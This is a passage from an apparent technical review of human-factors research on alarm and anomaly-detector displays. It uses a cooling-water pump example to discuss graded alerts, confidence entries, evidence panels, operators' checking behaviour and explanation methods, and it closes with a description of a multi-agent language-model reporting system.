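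In the first experiment, the binary alarm made as many false alarms as misses. With three alert levels instead of two, the pilots were no better at detecting conflicts, and their tracking error was higher (282 against 265). In the second experiment, the binary alarm made four times as many false alarms as misses. When tracking was difficult, the pilots were less accurate with three levels than with two, and they were also slower if the alerts were visual.

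The middle level covered the cases that were hardest to judge, and only about half of those aircraft were true conflicts. An amber signal therefore interrupted the pilots without helping them decide. In a dissertation with four experiments on the same kind of display, Colcombe also found that graded alerts did not offset the drawbacks of a lower threshold. This supports the result, but not independently, because it comes from the same line of research.

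Zhou's results are the least favourable to graded alarms. The main measure was sensitivity, or how well a person separates bags with a forbidden item from bags without one:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. At 70% and 80% reliability, the binary and graded alarms did not differ significantly. At 90%, the aid alone had a *d*′ of 2.56. Participants with the binary alarm did about 11% better than the aid alone, but those with the graded alarm reached 1.87 (*p* = 0.003 between formats). Zhou suggests that when an aid is almost always right, extra messages only add confusion.

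The participants must have made many mistakes on images for which the aid gave a clear and usually correct message, because confusion about the middle grades cannot easily explain such a large drop. At 90% reliability, only 16 of 100 images received "Warning" or "Possible safe". Someone who followed every "Danger" and "Safe" message and flipped a coin for the other 16 would have a *d*′ of about 2.4.

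The result may also be a fluke, because each reliability level had only six participants. Zhou recruited 21 students but analysed only 18. One was excluded for being less accurate than the aid, yet the average participant with graded alarms at 90% reliability was also less sensitive than the aid. Zhou does not explain what happened to the other two students.

### Why the results differ

The experiments gave people very different amounts of extra information. The table below compares how often the binary alarm and each grade of alert were right, calculated from the published message counts where necessary.

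| Experiment | Binary alarm | Top grade | Lower grades of alert | Effect of grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiczorek and colleagues, three stages | 43% | 88% | 29% | Fewer errors |
| Wiczorek and colleagues, four stages | 43% | 88% | 50% and 18% | Fewest errors |
| Wickens and Colcombe, first experiment | 78% | 81% | 48% | Worse tracking |
| Wickens and Colcombe, second experiment | 72% | 71% | 50% | Worse when tracking was difficult |
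| Zhou, 70% reliability | 50% | 69% | 41% | No significant difference |
| Zhou, 80% reliability | 63% | 77% | 44% | No significant difference |
| Zhou, 90% reliability | 79% | 89% | 43% | Lower sensitivity |

Grades clearly helped only when the binary alarm was usually false and the top grade was usually true. In the cockpit experiments, the top grade was hardly more reliable than the binary alarm it replaced, so the pilots had another signal to interpret but learned almost nothing from it.

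Access to other data may also matter. The students in the chemical plant could not check an alert, so they had only its grade to go on. The pilots could see the traffic and the screeners could see the bags, so a grade could add less. *Alarm strategy and complexity predictions of operator response* used a series of alarms like those in a control room and also reports advantages for likelihood alarms, which suggests that the benefit is not limited to one laboratory.

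Most plant detectors produce mostly false alarms, as in the chemical-plant experiment, so grades seem worth trying. But in every experiment with known rates, at least 30% of cases were real events, and no participant had to stay attentive for weeks while even the top-grade alarms were usually false. The pump's supervisors would have to, because only 5 of its 14 highest-scoring alarms were real.

### Words, numbers and colours

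People who would have to use such predictions often dislike seeing a number. SafeOPS, a European research project, developed software that predicts go-arounds, in which a pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away. A go-around may bring the aircraft too close to another that the controller has just cleared for take-off. *Human Factors Analysis of the Impact of Providing Probabilistic Risk Information* (Humm and Abate, 2022) describes workshops in which nine air traffic controllers watched animations of real traffic with predictions added, then discussed the design.

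Six of the nine controllers preferred a simple warning when the probability passed a threshold, typically 90% or more, to a percentage. Two found the percentage hard to interpret. Four worried that a number beside the aircraft's call sign might look like part of it. One controller wanted to see the probability because a rising or falling value would show how the situation was developing. Humm and Abate also warn that people misjudge stated probabilities, sometimes judging them closer to 50% and sometimes exaggerating them. They recommend showing only highly likely go-arounds, marked with a colour and the letters "GA".

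These are the controllers' opinions about an animation, and they never used the tool while directing traffic. Their preference also depends on what happens when the tool is wrong. At one airport, about 35 of every 10,000 approaches ended in a go-around. An early version of the software would have predicted 14 or 15 of them and made about 2 false predictions. The controllers could accept this, since an unpredicted go-around leaves them no worse off than they are today, and a false prediction might only delay a departure. But at the cooling-water plant, a 90% threshold would hide every alarm in the pump's history, including the ten real faults.

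Each format has its own problems:

- **Words** are quick to read but vague. In the chemical-plant experiment, the four-stage system displayed "probably too high" for alerts that were true half the time, and the binary system displayed "too high" for alerts that were usually false. The students learned the true rates during practice, but a supervisor may have only the words.
- **Numbers** can be exact, but a figure such as 8.3% suggests more precision than 36 past alarms can support. "About 1 in 12" is less likely to mislead, and is a reminder that the figure comes from counting cases.
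- **Colours** attract attention quickly but may already have another meaning. If red stands for high priority, as suggested for the alarm list, it can't also stand for high confidence.

The pump's alarm has high priority and low confidence, so a single colour for both would misrepresent one of them. It is better to use colour only for priority and show confidence as a frequency in plain text. Supervisors can read "about 1 in 12" without a legend and easily tell it from "about 1 in 3".

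If the display uses grades, a score that hovers near a threshold may make the grade flicker. The software can prevent this by setting a lower threshold for leaving a grade than for entering it. For example, an alarm could enter the top grade at a score of 8 and leave it only when the score falls below 7.5.

### The pump's confidence entry

The original entry, "about 1 in 12 such alarms has been real", does not define "real". A faulty flow meter is also a real problem, and it caused half of the similar alarms. The entry should specify which event the probability refers to.

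| Field | When shown | Entry for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Always | About 1 in 12 similar alarms was a fault in the pump or its intake |
| Basis for the confidence | On request | 3 of 36 investigated alarms with scores from 6 to 8; 3 others never explained; plausible range 2% to 22% |
| Rarity of the score | On request | About 1 in 500 healthy windows scores 7.3 or more |

The range is wide, but the entry is precise enough for the supervisor to decide whether to look at the outlet pressure. A shutdown would cost 240,000 dollars, so at a probability of 1 in 12 the expected loss from ignoring the alarm is 20,000 dollars. At 2%, the bottom of the range, it is still 4,800 dollars, far more than the check would cost.

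## Letting the supervisor check an alarm against the data

When only about 1 in 12 similar alarms was a real fault, the supervisor has good reason to check before acting. The check may take seconds if the display shows the relevant data, and much longer if the supervisor has to look for them. *Sintel* (Alnegheimish, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a satellite company that received about 20 alarms a day from spacecraft with some 37,000 signals each. Its engineers often reviewed the suspicious periods in plain data files, then opened the individual signals in separate software.

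### What to put in the evidence panel

An evidence panel is the part of the display that the supervisor opens to check an alarm. Its main item is a plot of the measured and expected signals on the same axes. Forecasting and reconstruction detectors already produce the expected signal. On the pump's plot, the lines run together and then drift apart over 90 minutes, so the supervisor can see that the flow fell steadily rather than all at once.

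The same plot should show the threshold in units of flow. If the pump's score grows with the square of the gap, the threshold of 5.0 corresponds to a flow about 10% below the expected value (12% × √(5.0/7.3) ≈ 9.9%). The supervisor can learn more from a line at that level than from the scores "7.3 against 5.0".

The plot should start well before the anomaly. In *Combining Exploratory Analysis and Automated Analysis for Anomaly Detection*, Shah, Abualhaol and colleagues (2017) built a prototype that monitors the routing messages internet networks exchange. They replayed a 2008 incident in which a Pakistani telecom company accidentally diverted YouTube's traffic to itself. Routing updates were infrequent from about midnight to 6 p.m., then rose sharply at about 6:30. An analyst can compare the rise with the quiet hours before it. For the pump, a week of data would cover the normal changes between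 day and night and between weekdays and weekends.

In the same prototype, an analyst can select a period or the highest values in one chart, and the other charts then show only the matching data. Shah and colleagues intend this to help analysts judge whether the automated analysis is correct and whether it is meaningful. For example, the analysis may be correct that the pump's flow fell by 12%, but the fall may not be meaningful if the plant simply needs less cooling. Shah and colleagues report no test of whether analysts judge either better with the prototype.

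Similar past cases are useful too, but the panel should always include at least one that was a real fault. Of the 36 investigated alarms with scores like the pump's, 3 were real faults. If the panel showed five of the 36 at random, there would be a 63% chance that all five were false alarms, and the supervisor might conclude that such alarms are never real.

### Checking with data the detector did not use

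A check is informative only if its result tends to differ between true and false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 120 alarms like the pump's come from real faults, and that the outlet pressure is low in 9 of those 10 and in 6 of the other 110.

| What the supervisor sees | Real faults | Other causes | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow plot shows a fall | 10 | 110 | 8% |
| Outlet pressure is low | 9 | 6 | 60% |
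| Outlet pressure is not low | 1 | 104 | 1% |

The flow plot can't confirm the alarm, because a fall in measured flow triggered it. A supervisor who sees the fall on the plot and decides the alarm must be real has counted the same evidence twice. The outlet pressure adds information because this detector uses only the flow and the pump's speed.

Even a second look at the flow can help if it bypasses a processing step where the detector may have gone wrong. Detectors rarely work on raw readings. One of Sintel's methods, for example, first combines the readings into equal time intervals and fills gaps with the signal's average. The satellite engineers found that some of the events it detected were artefacts of this aggregation. A plot of the aggregated data would show the same artefacts, so the panel needs a link to the raw readings. Sintel's display lets engineers compare a signal at several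 levels of aggregation.

The expected signal can also be wrong. If the plant is running in a mode that the detector's model does not cover, the gap on the plot will look just as convincing as one caused by a real loss of flow. The panel can help the supervisor catch this error by also plotting the flow recorded on an earlier day at the same speed and load.

Some detectors already use every sensor on the equipment, so independent evidence about their alarms must come from elsewhere, such as the temperature of the machines that the water cools, a portable flow meter clamped to the pipe, or a person who goes to look. At Marshall, the analysts used the software that had raised the leak alarms to explain them, while residents were reporting the smell of oil.

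People who work with detectors professionally seem to want to check the results themselves. *PIXAL* (Montambault, Brumar and colleagues, 2022) reports how six analysts, five at a car insurer and one in health care, search for anomalies in business data. None of them felt comfortable reporting a detector's results without inspecting them first. They explained that an algorithm works without knowledge of the business, so it may flag something that is statistically unusual but unremarkable, and that inspecting the results gives them confidence in them. They mostly inspected results by writing code, which they found burdensome.

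PIXAL, the tool that Montambault and colleagues built for such analysts, includes both a circular check and a more independent one. One screen compares the anomaly scores of a suspicious group of records with those of all the others. High scores confirm only that the detector scored the group as unusual. Another screen lets the analyst bring in other data. In the worked example, the detector uses the quantity, price and cost of sales, and the analyst investigates unusually low sales in three north-eastern US states one winter. The records also show heavy precipitation and low temperatures in those weeks, which suggests that storms kept customers away. This is new evidence because the detector had not used the weather, but it is not proof. The tool suggests any attribute whose correlation with the anomaly score exceeds 0.3, and some may do so by chance.

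Three analysts who saw a demonstration liked the tool, and one said, "I trust them more knowing that I can easily check". But the study did not measure whether their checks led to correct conclusions, and a circular check might raise trust just as much. An earlier prototype let analysts steer the search for patterns, and some steered it towards the explanation they already expected. A supervisor who can choose any signal may also favour the explanation they expect, so the evidence panel should first show a fixed set of signals, including those most likely to contradict the first guess.

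### Four experiments on checking alarms

Manzey and colleagues studied how access to a check changes people's responses to alarms, in four experiments with 256 students in total. As in the chemical-plant experiment on graded alarms, the students ordered chemicals and decided whether to send containers for rework. About six containers passed each minute, each with a red light for a suspected bad product or a green light for a good one. A correct decision earned two points, a wrong one lost two, and a correct order earned 1.5.

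The alarm system always had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. The experimenters varied only the share of bad containers, which changed the predictive values:

| Bad containers | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 98% |
| 18% | 30% | 93% |
| 33% | 50% | 86% |
| 54% | 70% | 72% |
| 81% | 90% | 41% |

Each student worked under one of these five conditions. Before the experiment, they practised on 100 containers with feedback and then saw the true numbers of hits, misses and false alarms.

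The next table gives the most common response to a red light in each experiment.

| Experiment | Students | Possible check | PPV 10% | PPV 30% | PPV 50% | PPV 70% | PPV 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | None | Ignore | Ignore | Divided | Act | Act |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | Check | Check | Check | Check | Act |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | Check | Check | Check | Check | Act |
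| 4 | 60 | As in experiment 2, with an extra task | Ignore | Check | Check | Act | Act |

The students in experiment 1, who could not check the alarms, used two main strategies. The study defined extreme responding as acting on at least 90% of alarms or ignoring at least 90% of them. Probability matching means acting on a share of alarms roughly equal to the PPV. The counts below are for the second half of the experiment, calculated from the published statistics where necessary.

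| PPV | Ignored nearly all | Acted on some | Acted on nearly all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 4 (on average, 20% of alarms) | 1 |
| 30% | 5 | 5 (47%) | 1 |
| 50% | 4 | 7 (66%) | 1 |
| 70% | 0 | 5 (84%) | 6 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If a student acts on a share *r* of the alarms and has no way to tell true ones from false ones, then

share of correct decisions = *r* × PPV + (1 − *r*) × (1 − PPV)

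At a PPV of 30%, ignoring every alarm gives 70% correct decisions, while acting on 30% of alarms to match the PPV (*r* = 0.3) gives only 58%. The students with mixed responses acted on 47% of alarms, which would give about 51% correct decisions. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students were reluctant to ignore alarms completely and chose a compromise.

Of the 35 students whose alarms had a PPV of 50% or less, 16 ignored nearly every alarm, an extreme form of the cry-wolf effect. At PPVs of 10% and 30%, ignoring alarms earned the most points, because a miss was penalised no more than a needless rework. In a plant where a miss is far worse, the same behaviour could be disastrous. If alarms in such a plant can't be checked, Manzey and colleagues recommend binding instructions to respond to every one, like those airline pilots have for collision warnings.

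In experiment 2, students could check a container by opening a menu, selecting the container and waiting two seconds for an image of the heat inside it. The image always showed correctly whether the product was bad. The whole check took about 8 seconds, during which the student could not work on orders.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when students could check alarms against the data. No student ignored as many as 90% of alarms, and only two of the 32 with a PPV (the share of alarms that are correct) of 10% or 30% ignored more than half. Manzey and colleagues had expected students to check most often at a PPV of 50%, where the doubt is greatest, and rarely at 10% or 90%. But the rate of checking did not differ significantly between PPVs of 10% and 70%, and dropped only at 90%. Students accepted a one-in-ten risk of needless rework but not the same risk of a miss, although the penalties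 were equal.

As a result, students made the best decisions when the alarms were least reliable. They decided correctly on 98% of alarms at a PPV of 10%, but on only 82% at 70% and 87% at 90%. At a PPV of 90%, they would have done slightly better by acting on every alarm, which would have been correct 90% of the time.

In Experiment 3, students had to check the pressure as well as the temperature, which lengthened each check to about 14 seconds. They checked somewhat less overall, but the pattern across PPVs was the same. Only three of the 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms.

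Experiment 4 went back to the shorter check but increased the workload with a third task, opening and closing valves in the right order to replace coolant. At a PPV of 10%, students now ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90% of them. At 70%, they acted on most alarms without checking. Checking remained the most common response at 30% and 50%.

Workload also affected how often students checked green lights. In experiment 2, lowering the NPV (the percentage of green lights that were correct) from 98% to 93% raised the share of green lights that students checked from zero to about 40%. With the extra task, the same change raised it to only about 9%.

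The pump's PPV of 8% is closest to the 10% condition. If the results carry over, its supervisor will check most alarms on an ordinary shift but may ignore them when busy. This could happen during a flood of alarms, when a real fault is more likely than usual.

These results call for caution because the students had an alarm every few seconds, while the pump's detector raises at most about 16 a day. Both 8 and 14 seconds are short compared with the time it takes to send a technician to look at a valve. The laboratory check also settled every case, while checks on real data often leave cases open. Six satellite experts who reviewed signals with Sintel tagged 110 events. They judged 53% normal, confirmed 11 anomalies, added 6 events of their own, and marked the rest, about a third, for further investigation.

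### What checking costs

Checking an alarm takes time away from other work. In the three conditions with a PPV of 50% or less, students with the 8-second check sent an average of 61 orders per block of 100 containers, compared with 75 for students without a check. The difference of 14 orders was worth 21 points.

Whether this was worthwhile depends on the PPV. At 10%, about 42 of 100 containers set off an alarm, and 4 of those were bad. Checking every alarm instead of ignoring them all corrected at most 4 wrong decisions, a gain of 16 points. At 50%, there were about 53 alarms, half of them true, so the possible gain was more than 100 points. On these figures, checking nearly made up for the lost orders even at 10%, although Manzey and colleagues call frequent checking at low PPVs "over-checking". The comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different students and the lost orders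 are an average over three conditions.

For the pump, the balance is clearer, because the expected loss from ignoring the alarm far outweighs the effort of reading a pressure gauge. But many such checks add up to a heavier workload, which discourages supervisors from checking.

People also check less as a detector improves. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier studies and found that the rate of cross-checking fell as the PPV rose (slope −0.52) and as the NPV rose (slope −0.90). The difference between the slopes was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.08). In later experiments in the same dissertation, participants accepted some loss of accuracy to give more attention to a tracking task. Those given information about how likely the aid was to be right adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than the others, which modestly supports displaying the confidence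 entry.

Skipping the check is sensible when the detector is nearly always right and acting on an alarm has minor consequences, as was the case for the students, but it is riskier when the consequences are serious. If a future detector for the pump had a PPV of 90%, one alarm in ten would still be false, and a supervisor who had stopped checking might shut down the plant because of a faulty meter.

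False alarms may also cause extra checking while the detector is silent. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer found that when risk was high, people using a system prone to false alarms re-checked more often after both alarms and silences. Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign of this effect, but they had not designed their experiments to look for it.

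Supervisors who can check the data may not also need alarms with several grades. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, 2015) reports two studies that combined graded alarms with access to the data while participants handled several tasks. Changing the proportions of the different grades did not affect performance. Graded alarms had no advantage over binary ones even when checking took more effort, which is when one would expect grades to help most. This fits the cockpit and X-ray experiments, where people could see the data and grades did not help. Grades may still have a small benefit that the studies did not detect, but for the pump, a quick view of the outlet pressure would probably help more than extra grades.

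### The pump's evidence panel

The panel for the cooling-water pump marks the items the detector used, so the supervisor can tell new evidence from a repetition of the alarm.

| Item | Entry for the pump | Used by the detector? |
|---|---|---|
| Measured and expected flow, past week | 12% below expected; steady until 90 minutes ago | Yes |
| Threshold | Line at about 10% below expected flow | Yes |
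| Flow at the same speed and load last week | Within 1% of the value expected today | Same meter, but independent of today's prediction |
| Raw flow readings | One per second; no gaps or filled-in values | Same meter, before processing |
| Outlet pressure | 21% below its usual value at this speed | No |
| Motor current | 7% below its usual value at this speed | No |
| Regulating valve | No command to close in the past 24 hours | No |
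| Similar past alarms | 36 cases with causes and pressure readings, including all 3 real faults | Only their scores |

The drop in outlet pressure is close to the 23% expected from a fault in the pump or its intake, and fits neither a faulty flow meter nor a closing valve. On the figures assumed earlier, the low pressure raises the probability of a real fault from 8% to about 60%. The low motor current also suggests that the flow has really fallen and that the fault is real, but the supervisor should not treat it as completely separate confirmation, since the two instruments may share a weakness.

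The experiment with the extra task suggests that a busy supervisor may not open the panel, so the most useful check should appear beside the alarm. The rest of the panel can stay available on request.

| Field | When shown | Entry for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Main check | Always | Outlet pressure 21% low, which fits a fault in the pump or its intake |
| Confidence | Always | Before the pressure check: about 1 in 12. With low pressure: about 6 in 10 |
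| Other evidence | On request | The evidence panel |

The confidence entry must show whether the estimate already takes the pressure reading into account. Otherwise, a supervisor who reads "6 in 10" and then notices the low pressure may raise the estimate again for the same evidence.

Once the supervisor finds the cause, the software should store it with the readings from the panel. The figure of 6 in 10 depends on how often the pressure was low in past faults and in past false alarms, and the plant can estimate that only if it has records of both.

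## Explaining why the detector raised the alarm

The detector raised the pump alarm because the measured flow is well below the flow that the model predicts for this pump speed. Debris in the intake may be causing the low flow. A supervisor who asks why an alarm sounded usually wants to know the cause in the plant, but an explanation derived from the detector can give only the discrepancy that triggered the alarm.

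*An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe G., 2021) borrows machine learning's distinction between global and local explanations. A global explanation describes an algorithm's overall logic, which is useful to the engineers who maintain a detector. During an alarm, a supervisor needs a local explanation, which describes how the algorithm reached one particular result. The explanation can be a ranking of signals, a nearby state that would count as normal, a rule or a written report.

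### Ranking signals by their share of the score

The pump's existing detector compares the flow with a prediction based on the pump's speed, so there is little to rank. Suppose the plant replaces it with a detector that rebuilds flow, outlet pressure and motor current together. For each signal, the software divides the gap between the measured and rebuilt values by the usual size of that gap in healthy operation. It then squares the results and adds them to get the score.

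| Signal | Gap | Usual gap | Gap ÷ usual gap | Squared | Share of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet pressure | 21% | 3% | 7 | 49 | 79% |
| Flow | 12% | 4% | 3 | 9 | 15% |
| Motor current | 7% | 3.5% | 2 | 4 | 6% |
| Total | | | | 62 | 100% |

Dividing a score among the signals in this way is called attribution. Here the screen would show the outlet pressure as the main contributor, and the supervisor might first check the pressure gauge for a fault. But debris blocking the intake could have lowered both the pressure and the flow, and no sensor measures debris.

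The pressure comes first only because it falls by a larger percentage than the flow and is normally steadier. If the pressure's usual gap were 10.5% instead of 3%, it would contribute 4 to the score instead of 49. The flow would then come first, with 9 out of a total score of 17, or 53%, even though the fault and the readings were the same.

Attribution by reconstruction error can also give healthy signals most of the anomaly score. Suppose a faulty flow meter reads 12% low while the pressure and current are normal. For simplicity, assume the three signals normally rise and fall by the same percentage and have the same usual gap between measured and rebuilt values. The model rebuilds all three from one weighted average, in which flow counts for three quarters and the other two for one eighth each. This average is 9% below normal, so the model rebuilds every signal as 9% low. The gap is then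 3 percentage points for the flow and 9 for each of the others. After squaring, the faulty meter receives 5% of the score and the two healthy signals receive 47% each.

The software can avoid this error by changing the inputs and recalculating the score. If it replaces the flow reading with a normal one, the score drops to zero. Replacing the pressure reading does not change the score, because that reading was already normal. The flow reading therefore accounts for the entire score.

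When several signals are abnormal at once, the result may depend on the order in which the software replaces their readings. Shapley values, a method from game theory, average each signal's effect over all possible orders, but the computation needed to calculate them exactly grows quickly with the number of signals. Replacing readings separately also creates combinations that could never occur in the plant, such as normal flow with very low pressure, and the detector's score for these may mean little.

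### Learning from what experts found useful

A large change may be only a symptom of a fault, and experts often know which changes are symptoms. Navarro and Rossi (2021), in *HURRA! Human readable router anomaly detection*, use this knowledge to rank the internal counters of network routers. A router can export about 70,000 counters, and engineers investigating a fault must find the few that matter.

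HURRA first puts all the counters on a common scale. After a detector has marked the anomalous period, the software scores each counter by how much its average changed:

score = |average during the anomaly − average at other times|

In one case, a router was dropping many packets because they had reached the limit on how many times routers may forward them. The expert did not flag the counter for these drops, because the packets were looping between routers and the loop was the problem to fix.

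To learn from such judgements, HURRA adjusts the scores using past cases:

adjusted score = score × (1 + *γ*⁺*K*⁺ − *γ*⁻*K*⁻)

*K*⁺ is the share of past cases in which experts flagged the counter as relevant. *K*⁻ is the share in which they did not flag it even though it scored higher than one they did. The two *γ* values set how much weight this history gets. The experts do no extra work, because the software takes the information from their reports on solved cases.

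Navarro and Rossi recommend setting *γ*⁺ to 1 and *γ*⁻ to 0. They found that large values of *γ*⁻ could make the ranking worse, perhaps because lessons about what to ignore transfer poorly from one network to another. With the recommended values, the adjustment can at most double a score, so it can't move a signal ahead of another that scores more than twice as high. For example, if the pump's outlet pressure scores 7 and its flow scores 3, the flow can't rank above the pressure, whatever experts flagged in the past. But if both *γ* values were 1, and experts had flagged the flow in 80% of past cases and passed over the pressure in 60%, the flow would score 5.4 and the pressure 2.8.

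HURRA was tested on faults at 28 internet providers, with between 6 and 373 counters per case. In one case with 39 counters, all 6 relevant ones were among the first 8. In another with 27 counters, the expert would have had to read the first 18 to see all 7 relevant ones. Ranking counters by the change in their average let engineers read, on average, over 50 fewer counters per case than with the alphabetical list they normally use.

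That saving depends on finding the anomalous period accurately. When Navarro and Rossi used the same detector settings for every provider, they considered the improvement too small to be worth deploying. When they used the best settings for each case, the results came close to those with the true anomalous periods, but they could identify those settings only because they had the experts' answers. Expert knowledge then saved only about two more counters per case, but any two cases had fewer than 5% of their counters in common, so there was little history to learn from.

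The test measured agreement with one expert's report on each case, not whether engineers found the fault sooner. Learning from reports could also reinforce a mistaken habit, such as the one the analysts at Marshall had formed. Navarro and Rossi suggest letting the user reduce the influence of past cases when a fault looks unusual.

### The nearest normal state

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the alarm to clear. For the pump's current detector, the flow, now 12% below the expected value, would have to be less than about 10% below it. This is easy to understand and shows how far the reading is beyond the threshold. But a flow 9.9% below the expected value is still halfway to an automatic shutdown, so the alarm could clear without the pump being healthy.

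When a detector uses several signals, the software usually looks for the smallest change that would clear the alarm, and the answer may be useless or even dangerous. Suppose the three-signal detector raises an alarm when its score exceeds 22, and the score is now 62. Correcting the flow alone would lower the score only to 53, but correcting the pressure would clear the alarm, so the screen might read "alarm would clear if outlet pressure were 9% low instead of 21%". A supervisor who took this as advice could raise the pressure by partly closing the valve after the pump, which would reduce the flow of cooling water even further.

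The software should therefore consider only states the plant can reach. One way is to search the records for the most similar period of healthy operation and show how it differed. It might show, for instance, that the flow and the pressure were both higher at the same speed and load last week. The display should also label the result as a comparison, so that nobody mistakes it for an instruction.

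### Rules

A rule gives the condition that led to the alarm, such as "flow more than 10% below the prediction for this speed". This rule describes the pump's present detector exactly. For a more complex detector, the software may have to fit a simple rule that approximates it, and the rule's results will sometimes differ from the detector's. The display should then show how often the two match, especially on alarms like the current one.

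A short rule may also leave out much of the reasoning. The maintenance aid that Rajabiyazdi and colleagues tested uses five measurements, with weights that add up to 1, but its rules include only those with a weight of at least 0.2. If one measurement had a weight of 0.24 and the other four had 0.19 each, the rule would include only the first, which accounted for less than a quarter of the decision.

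### Do explanations improve decisions?

An explanation can help people understand a decision aid without improving their decisions. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues cite an experiment by Adhikari and colleagues in which participants performed worst when they were told how the aid worked, yet reported understanding it better. When decisions do improve, people may be accepting more correct advice or rejecting more wrong advice. Rejecting wrong advice matters most for the pump, since most of its alarms are false.

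Three experiments compared the decisions people made when they were shown reasons and when they weren't, or when the reasons were more or less detailed. The experiment by Rajabiyazdi and colleagues is closest to the pump case. They asked 24 chemical engineering students to judge whether a valve, pump or cooler in a hydraulic system was working normally, malfunctioning slightly or failing. An aid suggested an answer, which was correct in 40 of 48 trials. Depending on the block of trials, the aid also showed the weights it gave its five measurements, its rules, both or neither.

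In the next experiment, people looked for unusual behaviour in ships rather than equipment. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) analysed data from 126 people who steered a ship on a screen with six other ships. One of the six was always hostile and either approached the participant's ship or copied its movements. After five moves, an aid highlighted the most suspicious ship. Half the participants also saw a reason, for example that ship 2 had shadowed theirs for 13 of the last 15 moves.

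In the third study, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. An aid recommended a vehicle rather than detecting anomalies, and it was correct 75% of the time. In half the missions, the screen also showed how the aid had scored each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, including any effects of weather and other conditions.

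The table shows what changed when people received the reasons or the additional detail.

| Experiment | Accepting correct advice | Rejecting wrong advice | Trust in the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajabiyazdi and colleagues | No significant change (*p* = 0.12) | No significant change (*p* = 0.83) | No significant change |
| Patton and colleagues | Agreement with all advice, right or wrong: 86% without reasons, 88% with (not significant) | 32% without reasons, 26% with (not significant) | Rose from 5.0 to 5.5 out of 7 |
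| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft | More often (by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations) | No significant change | Rose |

None of the three found that explanations helped people reject wrong advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's result is the most striking because their detailed display made the aid's mistakes visible. For example, if the aid had overlooked the effect of rain on a vehicle, the rain symbol was missing from its graph. Participants decided faster, reported less workload and were better overall at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, but only because they accepted more of the correct advice. They also became more likely to agree with the aid in general.

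The other two experiments are weaker evidence about explanations, because the participants may not have needed them. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues had trained the students to work out each component's state from the sensor readings, which were on the screen in every condition. Each block also had only two wrong suggestions, too few to measure precisely how often students rejected them. In the experiment by Patton and colleagues, people who picked the right ship also identified its behaviour correctly 93% of the time, whether or not the aid showed a reason. They seemed to read the reason, since they paused longer when it first appeared, but they could mostly see for themselves what it described. The highlighting itself raised accuracy from roughly 50% to 75%, though the aid alone would have reached 87%.

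Despite these results, giving people an aid's reasoning usually improves their performance, according to two reviews and a meta-analysis that Patton and colleagues cite. In their report for the nuclear industry, Skraaning and colleagues found a more mixed record for displays based on the SAT model. The displays sometimes improved task performance, as the model predicts, but had little or no effect on situation awareness.

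The benefit may depend on how often people expect the aid to be wrong. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2024), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues told participants how reliable an aid was before each block of trials. According to the summary by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, more detailed explanations helped people reject wrong advice when the aid was less reliable, but not when it was highly reliable. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people may not examine an explanation closely if they already trust the aid. The pump's supervisor expects most alarms to be false, so might read the explanation more carefully than the students in the 2024 experiment did.

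When people saw that an aid had low confidence, they doubted its advice more but did not use its explanations to check whether the advice was wrong. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft showed half of their participants a label with each recommendation, marking the aid as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. When it was only somewhat confident, participants rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, so the labels brought no overall benefit. Adding detailed explanations did not change this.

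### Experiments with professionals

Most of these participants were students or people recruited online. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) instead reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. In the first two, crews performed better when displays showed the activity of automation that works on individual components, such as controllers, interlocks and protection systems. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures, and its displays did not produce the same benefit. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues, who include Jamieson, describe the outcome more negatively. They say that as the automation became more capable, operators who received more information performed worse, although their trust was better calibrated.

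The displays in these experiments showed what automation was doing to the plant, not why a detector had raised an alarm. The experiments are therefore better evidence for showing the pump's automatic responses than for explaining its anomaly score. The contrast between the experiments also suggests caution if the plant later adds an AI agent to carry out the whole response.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that studies of experts in realistic tasks, including soldiers, nuclear operators and ship navigators, have generally found benefits from explanations. But they cite the navigation research, by van de Merwe and colleagues, as a reason for caution when decisions are urgent. A supervisor with 55 minutes has time to read an explanation, while one with 2 minutes needs to see the possible responses first.

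In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people who could choose the level of detail used automation no more accurately than people with a fixed level. Designers therefore still need to decide how much explanation the detector shows by default.

### Reports written by language models

Large language models can put a detector's output into words, as in AURA, the system for underwater robots. *Detecting Time Series Anomalies Like an Expert* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, which goes further by using several language-model agents to detect anomalies in a single signal and explain them.

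Four of the agents look for different forms of anomaly: isolated points, lasting shifts, changes in a regular cycle, and distorted patterns. Each uses numerical tools to analyse the original data. Another agent compares their findings and decides which anomalies to keep. The last one writes a report with the following parts:

- a summary of one or two sentences, including whether immediate action is necessary;
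- the normal range, trend and other characteristics of the signal;
- the location, type, confidence, severity and scope of impact of each anomaly;
- an overall alarm level and the reason for it;
- recommendations for action and further checks.

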